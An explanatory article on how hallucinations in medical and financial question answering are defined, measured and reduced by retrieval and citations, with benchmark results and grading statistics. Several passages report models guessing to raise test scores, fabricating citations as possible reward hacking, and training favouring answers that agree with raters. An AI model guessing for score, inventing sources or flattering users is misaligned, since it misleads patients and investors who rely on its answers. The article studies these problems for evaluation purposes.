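# Hallucination in medical and financial question answering: how it is measured, and what retrieval and citations do about it

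## What hallucinations are and how a system that cites sources works

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its cited source does not support. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and write answers one word, or part of a word, at a time. People now ask them medical and financial questions, and developers try to reduce errors by having the system search a set of documents before answering and cite what it finds.

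Researchers define hallucination differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which excludes a true statement with a bad citation. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content.

### Kinds of error

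Two invented cases show what can go wrong. In the first, a hospital loads a blood pressure guideline into its question-answering system. Drug treatment starts at a systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) of 140 in that guideline. A doctor asks for the current threshold, and the system answers 130, with a link to the guideline.

In the second case, an investor asks for a manufacturer's revenue in fiscal 2025. The company's 10-K, the annual filing that US regulators require, lists $4.2 billion for 2025 next to $3.8 billion for 2024. The system answers $3.8 billion and cites the filing.

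The clinical answer is an unfaithful statement because the supplied document contradicts it. It is also a factual error if it is false about the world, which a grader can't determine from the document alone. Suppose the guideline's publisher lowered the threshold to 130 last month and the hospital has not yet loaded the new edition. The clinical answer would then be true even though the cited document contradicts it, and an answer that repeated the document's 140 would be faithful but factually wrong. A grader who checks answers against the supplied document and a grader who checks them against current medicine would disagree about both answers.

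The financial answer is both unfaithful and factually wrong, but it is harder to catch because anyone who searches the filing for "3.8" will find it. The answer gives that number for the wrong year.

Both answers also contain a misattribution, which is a reference to a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked about recent trials of a cancer drug, cites a Phase III trial with 90% efficacy when no such trial exists. To separate sloppy references from fabricated ones, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. A count of fabrications made by that rule will include some references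 to real publications.

An omission can do harm, but it falls outside the definition of a hallucination because it is not a statement. For example, the hospital's guideline might set a higher threshold, 150, for patients over 80. If the system answers 140 without mentioning them, the document supports every word of the answer, yet an 84-year-old may get drugs that the guideline advises against. A checker that goes through the answer sentence by sentence will pass this answer, so evaluators have to look for omissions separately.

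There are other ways to classify hallucinations. Computer scientists often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Kim, Jeong and colleagues sort medical errors partly by cause, such as outdated references or incomplete chains of reasoning. In one of their cases, the answer recommends amoxicillin for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, which makes it unfaithful to the notes whatever the cause.

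### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of hallucination for each stage.

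Kalai's team begins its account of pretraining by distinguishing patterns from isolated facts. The training text contains many sentences about birthdays, so a model can learn how to write one, but a particular person's birthday may appear once or never, and the model may have no basis for the date. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

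The formal argument compares writing with judging. Take a model's probability for each possible statement, and label a statement "valid" whenever that probability exceeds a fixed cut-off. The model now works as a classifier, and one can test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

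where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from calibration (on calibrated probabilities, statements given a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time). For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only a couple of valid responses, counting "I don't know", so the middle term is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. If nothing in the training text separates the true date from the false ones, judging is close to a coin flip, and the formula then puts the error rate in writing close to its maximum.

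A related theorem links the hallucination rate to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and those appear often. A small company's quarterly margin is probably closer to a birthday than to a capital in how often it appears.

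Post-training should teach a model to abstain by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, if a correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so a model that guesses when unsure has an advantage over one that abstains.

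Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let *t* be the confidence below which the model should abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint has 2, a slip.) A model that is 60% likely to be right then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

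*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which answers nearly everything, scores slightly higher on plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. GPT-5-mini scores higher when the scoring rule includes stated penalties for errors.

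The remedy of rewarding abstention assumes that a model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right, and that this estimate governs whether it answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this assumption. They argue that a model's internal probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is and have nothing to do with truth, so rewarding abstention can only teach the model another phrase to produce. They conclude that reliable checks must come from outside the model, and point to their own validator, which compares claims with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

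An external check can work well even if something inside the model also tracks correctness, and there is evidence that something does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the measured confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B closely predicted its errors, with a correlation of −0.97 across confidence bands. Confidence also predicted when the model abstained, although the model tended to keep answering until its confidence fell below about 39%.

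The evidence better supports a narrower version of the objection, which is that models may have such an estimate and still fail to apply a stated threshold to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

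Larger models do somewhat better. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

The arithmetic about guessing and the criticism of the benchmarks are both sound, but it is less clear that a stated penalty will change what models do. Stating a rule in a prompt differs from training a model under that rule for years, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues have in mind, but the early signs are mixed. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on threshold-based targets, and it did not follow new thresholds consistently. Incentives are also not the only source of error in post-training. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), human raters prefer answers that agree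 with them, and training on their ratings favours agreement.

### From a question to a cited answer

A developer who cannot count on the model to abstain when it lacks a fact can use retrieval to supply that fact. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, which works in much the same way for financial filings.

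The people who run the system choose its documents, which in medicine may be clinical guidelines, journal articles and hospital protocols. Software then splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A badly placed cut can remove context that a passage needs. If the column headings "2025" and "2024" land in one passage and the revenue row in the next, the second passage has two revenue figures but no years. A cut can also separate a guideline's exception for patients over 80 from its main rule.

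**Turning passages into vectors.** A second, smaller model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred. It is trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The system stores each vector with its passage and, if it is carefully designed, with the document's title, date and page.

**Ranking.** When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. With lists of only two numbers, a question about revenue at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about revenue at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage about factory leases at (1, 0) scores 0.6,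 so the revenue passage ranks first. But a passage about the previous year's revenue, in almost the same words, would also score about 0.96, because similarity measures closeness of subject and wording, and a single digit in a date may barely change it.

**Adding passages to the prompt.** The system numbers the highest-ranking passages and places them in the prompt with the question. Kim, Sohn and colleagues used the top 16, so a passage ranked seventeenth had no effect on the answer. Designers often instruct the model to answer only from these passages and to abstain if they do not contain the answer. The model itself does not change, so an operator can add a new guideline to the source documents without retraining it.

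**Writing the answer.** The model now writes word by word as usual, drawing on both the supplied passages and the patterns from its training. It doesn't have to copy the passages, so if much of its training text gives a threshold of 130, it can write 130 instead of the supplied 140. This is one way the doctor's wrong answer could come about. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis covers models with and without search, and only testing can show whether retrieval lowers the number of errors in practice.

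Citation grounding means requiring the model to base its statements on named sources and show which source supports each one. In many systems, the model writes the citations as it answers, putting a passage number such as [3] after each sentence. That number is predicted text like the rest of the answer, and no mechanism ties it to the passage that shaped the sentence. If software fills in the title and link from its own records, the source will exist, and the main risk is that the model cites the wrong one. If the model writes out the reference itself, the source may not exist. In the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, annotators had to compare titles, source names and web addresses to work out which passage a reference pointed to.

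Other systems add citations after the model finishes its answer. A separate program splits the answer into claims (single checkable statements), searches for a passage that matches each one, and attaches the best match. The sources are again real, but the model may not have used them to produce the answer. This design also has the same weakness as the ranking step, so it can easily match a claim about 2025 revenue with a passage about 2024. If the program always attaches the nearest passage, unsupported claims will look sourced, so a sensible design removes or flags claims for which it finds no support.

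A chatbot without retrieval can still produce references, but it generates them from memory and may invent them, just as it may invent a person's birthday. This is puzzling because the one-off-fact argument predicts errors on facts that appear only once in the training data, whereas authors, journals and libraries all repeat the title of a published work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle in their 2026 paper and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

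Naboulsi tested how asking for citations affects fabrication by putting 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to 12 open models at various stages of training, varying only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through post-training, but reduced it in most of the purely pretrained models. A request for a longer answer did not account for the rise.

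The pattern fits the guessing argument, because a grader who counts sources without opening them will reward invented ones. Naboulsi's answer on whether such rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because simply following the instruction could produce the same result, and the experiment never changed the rewards used in training. Whatever the cause, telling a chatbot that cannot search to cite its sources may make its answers worse.

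### What medicine and finance have in common

Medicine and finance both depend on precise numbers in documents that go out of date. Publishers revise clinical guidelines and drug information as new evidence appears. Companies sometimes restate an earlier year's results, so two authentic filings can give different revenue for the same year. A system therefore has to find the right version of a document as well as the right subject.

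A small error can also lead to others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues point out that this can happen in medicine because its concepts are so interconnected, and that a wrong dose can kill. The investor in the earlier example faces a milder version of the problem. If they take $3.8 billion as the 2025 figure and compare it with 2024, they will conclude that the company did not grow, when its revenue rose by about 10.5%.

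Many readers cannot catch such mistakes. Patients often lack the training to judge medical advice, and a wrong answer in correct clinical language gives them little reason to doubt it. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, users may also assume that AI-generated text works like a traditional information source. A citation probably strengthens that impression, since few people will open a 200-page filing to check one number.

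Medicine and finance differ in how certain a grader can be of the right answer. A question about a reported figure has an exact answer if it specifies the company, period, unit and accounting definition, and a grader can check that answer against the filing. A grader can't be as certain about whether a company's shares are overpriced, because no filing contains the answer.

Medical questions are much more open to dispute, because guidelines from different bodies can conflict and competent doctors can read the same evidence differently. Kim, Sohn and colleagues measured how far pairs of their medical annotators agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.93 on whether a reference matched a given passage, but only 0.51 on whether a medical statement was factually correct.

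## How to count hallucinations and check the count

Suppose a hospital asks a model 100 questions. The model answers 60 correctly, answers 25 incorrectly and declines to answer 15. The hospital can report a hallucination rate of 25% of all questions, 29% of the questions the model answered, or 62.5% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate also depends on whether the hospital counts whole answers or individual claims, what it checks them against, how it treats minor errors, and how accurate the grader is.

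### The denominator

Dividing the 25 wrong answers by all 100 questions gives 25%. The hospital needs this figure to estimate how many false answers it will send out per thousand questions. Dividing by the 85 questions the model attempted gives 29%, the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. A doctor reading an answer needs the 29% figure, because the model has already chosen to answer.

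Dividing by the 40 questions that the model failed to answer correctly gives 62.5%. This rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. It leaves out correct answers, so a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculates its hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model does not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. Each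 question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The models answer from memory, without search, with a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model then marks each answer as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Two of the benchmark's measures are

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

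The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model is right more often than it is wrong. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model that declined every question would score 0. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored higher.

The table below shows how the choice of denominator changes the results. The GPT-5 figures and the accuracy of the two older Claude models come from Jackson and colleagues, and the 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the Claude Fable 5.1 results in September, and the newest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and leave out partly correct answers.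 The 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 is also calculated, from an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. Because those two figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

| Model and date of result | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
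| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's because it declines far more questions. The answers it does give are wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

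A very accurate model can have a high hallucination rate, as Claude Fable 5.1 did. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got about 672 right and 238 wrong, gave 24 partly correct answers and declined 66. Its accuracy was 67% of all questions, while its hallucination rate was 73% of the 328 questions it did not get right. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a lower hallucination rate of 63.6% but the same index, because Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

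A very low hallucination rate can also mislead. In the September 2026 scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It almost never gave a wrong answer, but a model can achieve that by almost never answering. Strong models can have low rates too. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest rate, at 4%.

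That current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it drops the public questions and those that had become too easy, adds new ones and repairs faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The new questions alone lowered models' index scores by two points on average. They can't explain the rise from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, which is much larger and in the opposite direction.

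The launch results for health and business rank the models but don't include error rates. Grok 4 did best on the health questions and GPT-5.1 on the business questions. Artificial Analysis now includes the scores for these domains in two broader indices. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *Healthcare & Medical Index* with 58, but accuracy on the health questions makes up only 25% of that score and avoiding hallucination 10%. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the *Finance & Accounting Index* with 65, where accuracy on the business questions makes up 25% of the score and avoiding hallucination 15%. The rest of each score comes from other skills, such as reasoning and using software tools, so neither index score can be converted into an error rate.

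A hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience would not apply to ordinary use either. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. Patients and investors ask many easier questions, often of systems that can search. The benchmark is better suited to comparing how models behave near the limits of what they know.

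### Answers or claims

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a longer one can contain 20 separate claims. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-claim answer contains no false claims is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About 33% of these answers then contain at least one error, so a company could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2% by counting claims or 33% by counting answers.

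Errors are rarely independent. If 200 answers contain 20 claims each and 80 of the 4,000 claims are false, the share of answers with an error can range from 2%, when the false claims completely fill four answers, to 40%, when each is in a different answer. Some clustering is likely, because a model that reads the wrong year's column will get every figure that depends on it wrong. An evaluator who wants to know how many answers contain an error should therefore count those answers directly.

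Counting claims requires a rule for splitting answers. The sentence "The guideline starts drug treatment at 140, or at 150 in patients over 80, and advises home readings first" makes three claims. A splitter has to carry the context into each one, so the second should read "The guideline starts drug treatment at 150 in patients over 80." If the splitter drops "in patients over 80", it turns a true claim into a false one, and the grader will record an error the model didn't make.

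The error rate also depends on how many claims the answer is split into. An answer with one false claim out of five has an error rate of 20%. If the model adds 15 safe claims, such as that high blood pressure is common, the rate falls to 5% even though the false claim is still there.

Min, Krishna and colleagues made claim-by-claim marking a standard method with *FActScore* (2023), and the procedure is still used. They asked models to write biographies and used a language model to split each one into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Human annotators corrected the splits and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Both versions have since been retired.

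Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic grader. For each fact, it retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether they support the fact. The best version's average scores came within two percentage points of the human averages. A grader can match the average and still misjudge many individual facts, if it accepts about as many unsupported facts as it rejects supported ones.

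Wei, Yang and colleagues extended the method to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits an answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs a series of Google searches and checks whether the results support the claim.

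The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that the FActScore annotators had already labelled, and it agreed with them on 72%. When the researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76 and with the annotators in 19. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human annotators.

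A score based only on the share of supported claims rewards a model for writing two safe sentences and stopping. Wei and colleagues therefore added a target length, *K*, the number of supported facts that a reader might want. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision (here, the share of claims that the search results support) with recall (here, the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1):

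F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* set at 64, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.16, so it scores 0.27. An answer with 64 supported claims and six unsupported ones scores 0.96. That ranking may suit someone who wants a full biography, but it would be a poor way to choose between two sets of dosing instructions, because the short, correct answer is plainly safer.

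Developers also use split-and-check routines inside answering systems to correct errors before a user sees them. If the same program then grades the answers, it will miss the same errors again, so the evaluator needs a separate grader.

### What the grader checks against

An answer key is the reference that takes the least work and is easiest to reuse. It works well for a reported revenue figure, but someone still has to decide how exact the answer must be. The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues print show how hard this can be. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the key has "100 million", but count "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the key has 28. They also accept a height of 1.75 metres when the key has 1.73. A financial evaluator would want a stricter and more consistent rule, such as a fixed tolerance for rounding and none for a wrong unit or year.

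Answer keys can also be wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected the keys for two long-document questions when it updated its test of how well hosting services preserve a model's accuracy (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1*, 2026). It also changed the grading model, and warned that the old and new raw scores on that part of the test were not directly comparable.

Graders who have the source passage can check whether an answer is faithful to it, which is what a hospital needs to know if it has already approved its guidelines. To catch factual errors as well, such as those from an outdated guideline, graders can mark each claim twice, once against the passage and once against current knowledge. A claim supported only by the passage points to a problem with the document collection, while one supported only by current knowledge suggests that the model ignored its sources.

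The open literature covers more questions than any answer key, but a claim may be true even if a search finds no support for it. The supporting trial may be behind a paywall or use another name for the drug. SAFE and FActScore both have a category for unsupported claims, and treating all of these claims as false will overstate factual errors, particularly on obscure subjects. Evaluators should therefore count contradicted claims separately from those for which no evidence was found.

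The remaining method is expert judgement, which suits questions that no document settles. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on Monperrus's own biography and so knew the facts better than anyone else. Medical experts rarely know the facts that well, and the annotators in the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues agreed only moderately on which statements were correct. If two qualified graders disagree about a claim, the evaluator can ask a third or report the claim as disputed. Taking one grader's view without reporting the disagreement makes the hallucination rate look more precise than it is.

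### Severity

Suppose system A makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers, all harmless, such as the wrong publication year for a guideline. System B makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, but four are wrong doses that could injure a patient. Most hospitals would choose A, even though its hallucination rate is 3% and B's is 1%.

Some evaluators would combine the errors into a weighted score. If a dangerous error counts five times as much as a minor one, A scores 30 and B scores 6 + 20 = 26, so B is still ahead. With a weight of ten, B scores 46 and A is ahead. Because the result depends on the weight, and reasonable people will choose different weights, the evaluator should publish the count for each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights.

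The severity levels need definitions before grading starts. In medicine, they could be based on the likely consequence of acting on the answer, from no effect to serious injury. In either field, the size of a numerical error is a poor measure of severity. Reporting revenue of $4.2 billion as $4.1 billion might not matter to an investor, but a small error could make a thin profit look like a loss, or make a company appear to meet a loan condition it had breached.

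AA-Omniscience doesn't grade severity. A wrong county in a 1963 court case costs a model as much as a wrong fact about a drug.

### Checking the grader

Both human graders and the models that now do much of the grading make mistakes. A common first check is to have two graders mark the same claims and see how often they agree.

Raw agreement looks impressive when errors are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 claims as false, but only five of the flags coincide. They agree on those five and on the 85 claims that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%. If each had flagged 10% of the claims at random, they would have agreed on 82% anyway (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

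κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two graders and with missing grades. It can treat severity levels as ordered, so that a disagreement between "harmless" and "dangerous" counts for more than one between neighbouring levels.

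Two graders can agree and both be wrong if they use the same faulty answer key, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers on AA-Omniscience because it matched human grading better than three other models did, but they give no figure for how closely it matched.

To correct a rate, the evaluator needs two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, which is the same thing as recall. Specificity is the share of acceptable claims that it passes. The flags in a test come partly from real errors and partly from false alarms:

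observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of claims, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. In a set of 1,000 claims, about 82 are false, and the grader catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 acceptable claims, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

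The correction matters more as models improve. With this grader, a model with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 6.7%. Halving the true rate to 1% would lower the observed rate only to about 5.9%, so a developer could easily conclude that the fix had barely worked. If the observed rate falls below 5%, the formula gives a negative number. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, or because the grader is more accurate on these answers than the evaluator assumed.

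Small errors in the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity also change the corrected rate. If its specificity is really 0.93, the 12% in the example corresponds to a true rate of 6.0%, and if it is 0.97, to 10.3%. The evaluator has to measure both properties on claims that people have checked carefully. Ideally, these claims come from the model under test, because a grader that reliably caught the obvious fabrications of a 2023 chatbot may miss the subtler errors of a 2026 one.

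A practical way to estimate the error rate is to have people check all 120 flagged claims and a random 200 of the other 880. Checking only the flagged claims would be less work, but it would measure only the grader's precision, not how many errors it missed. Suppose people confirm 74 errors among the flagged claims and find two among the 200. Two errors in 200 claims scale to about nine in 880, so the estimated total is roughly 83 errors in 1,000 claims, or 8.3%. This method needs no assumption about how the grader performed on some other test, but the estimate of missed errors is shaky because it rests on only two errors.

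A single summary score can't replace these figures. Monperrus found that leading models, used as graders, reached an F1 of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. F1 combines precision and recall and doesn't count the acceptable claims that a grader correctly passes, so it doesn't give the specificity needed for the correction.

### How many questions are enough

Even with perfect grading, the measured rate of wrong answers is uncertain because the test includes a limited number of questions. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For 25 wrong answers in 100, the interval runs from roughly 17% to 34%. Halving its width takes about four times as many questions.

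The choice of denominator also affects the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer about 630 of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly. Its hallucination rate is about 57% of those 630, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way from sampling alone. Its share of wrong answers among all 3,000 questions has a margin of only about 1 point.

Claims from the same answer aren't fully independent, because their errors tend to occur together. If 50 answers contain 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1, the effective sample size is not 1,000 but 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 345. A confidence interval that ignores this correlation will be too narrow.

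Repeating the same questions reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness in a model's output. In its test of hosting services, Artificial Analysis increased the repeats per long-document question from 10 to 25, and the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. To learn how the model would do on different questions, the evaluator has to write new ones.

Comparing two systems on the same questions is more efficient than testing each on its own set. Suppose a system makes 24 errors in 300 answers before a fix and 15 after it. With two separate sets of questions, that difference could easily be chance. With a shared set, the evaluator can focus on the questions where the results differ. If the fix removed 12 errors and introduced three, 15 results changed. A fair coin tossed 15 times would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3, in either direction, only about 3.5% of the time.

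A system can make no errors in a test and still have a substantial error rate. If it gives wrong answers 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent answers are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero errors in 300 answers therefore allows a true error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital system that handles 10,000 questions a month would give about 100 wrong answers. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free answers approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. If the grader catches only 90% of errors, the limit after 300 answers rises to about 1.1%.

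Monperrus reports that several leading models, including the GPT-5 family, made no errors about the biography. The same caution applies to that result, and getting one person's life right is weak evidence that a model will be accurate about drug doses or company accounts.

### What a published rate must state

Published hallucination rates sometimes change without any change to the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the rate on its GPT-6 Astra launch page from 4.2% to 2% about two hours after the announcement. OpenAI also lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The new model hallucinated about a third as often as the old one according to the original figures, and about a fifth as often according to the revised ones. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its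 best estimate of the available models' performance.

To be usable, a published rate should come with:

- the definition of an error, and the raw numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers, from which a reader can work out any of the denominators
- the unit (answers or claims) and, for claims, the splitting method and the average number per answer
- the reference the grader used, with its date, and the treatment of claims for which no evidence turned up
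- the source and number of the questions, and whether anyone selected them for difficulty
- the exact model version and settings, the prompt, whether the model could search, and the date of the test
- the number of errors at each level of severity
- who or what did the grading, with its sensitivity and specificity on a sample checked by people
- a confidence interval that allows for claims from the same answer

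## What tests of medical answers have found

Published error rates for medical answers range from under 3% to over 80%. The highest rates come from researchers who hid a false detail in the question, and the lowest from researchers who counted only errors that could seriously injure a patient. Most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced.

### Questions with a false detail planted in them

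Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, built patient cases containing an invented detail, such as a result from a blood test that does not exist. A careful doctor would ask what the test was. They counted a hallucination whenever a model instead elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the result meant.

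The team collected 5,400 answers from six models on 300 cases, according to the software vendor Respan (2026). That is three answers per case from each model, which fits the three set-ups they compared: default settings, an added warning in the prompt, and a changed temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is).

One test gave six models medical cases that contained a false detail, with and without a warning. Without the warning, the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, and short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

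These rates apply only to questions that contain an invented detail. If one question in 50 had one, a 66% rate would mean errors of this kind in about 1.3% of all answers, and the warning would reduce that to about 0.9%. Nobody knows the real proportion. Patients garble drug names and misread test results, but few describe tests that don't exist.

A test made up entirely of false details also can't show whether the warning makes a model reject real terms. A model that dismissed every unfamiliar term as an error would get a perfect score but be useless to a doctor asking about a rare disease. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses a mix of questions better suited to catching this. Of its 100 orthodontic questions, 45 name something that does not exist, so any substantive answer to those is wrong. The paper also sorts errors into clinical,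 operational and epistemic tiers, because acting on an invented treatment protocol is quite different from looking up an invented reference.

The largest test with planted errors is the Medical Hallucination Benchmark (*MHB*), which has 4,695 questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert "hallucination traps" into realistic medical material. The 14 types of trap include invented drugs, non-existent guidelines, outdated treatments and made-up steps in a procedure.

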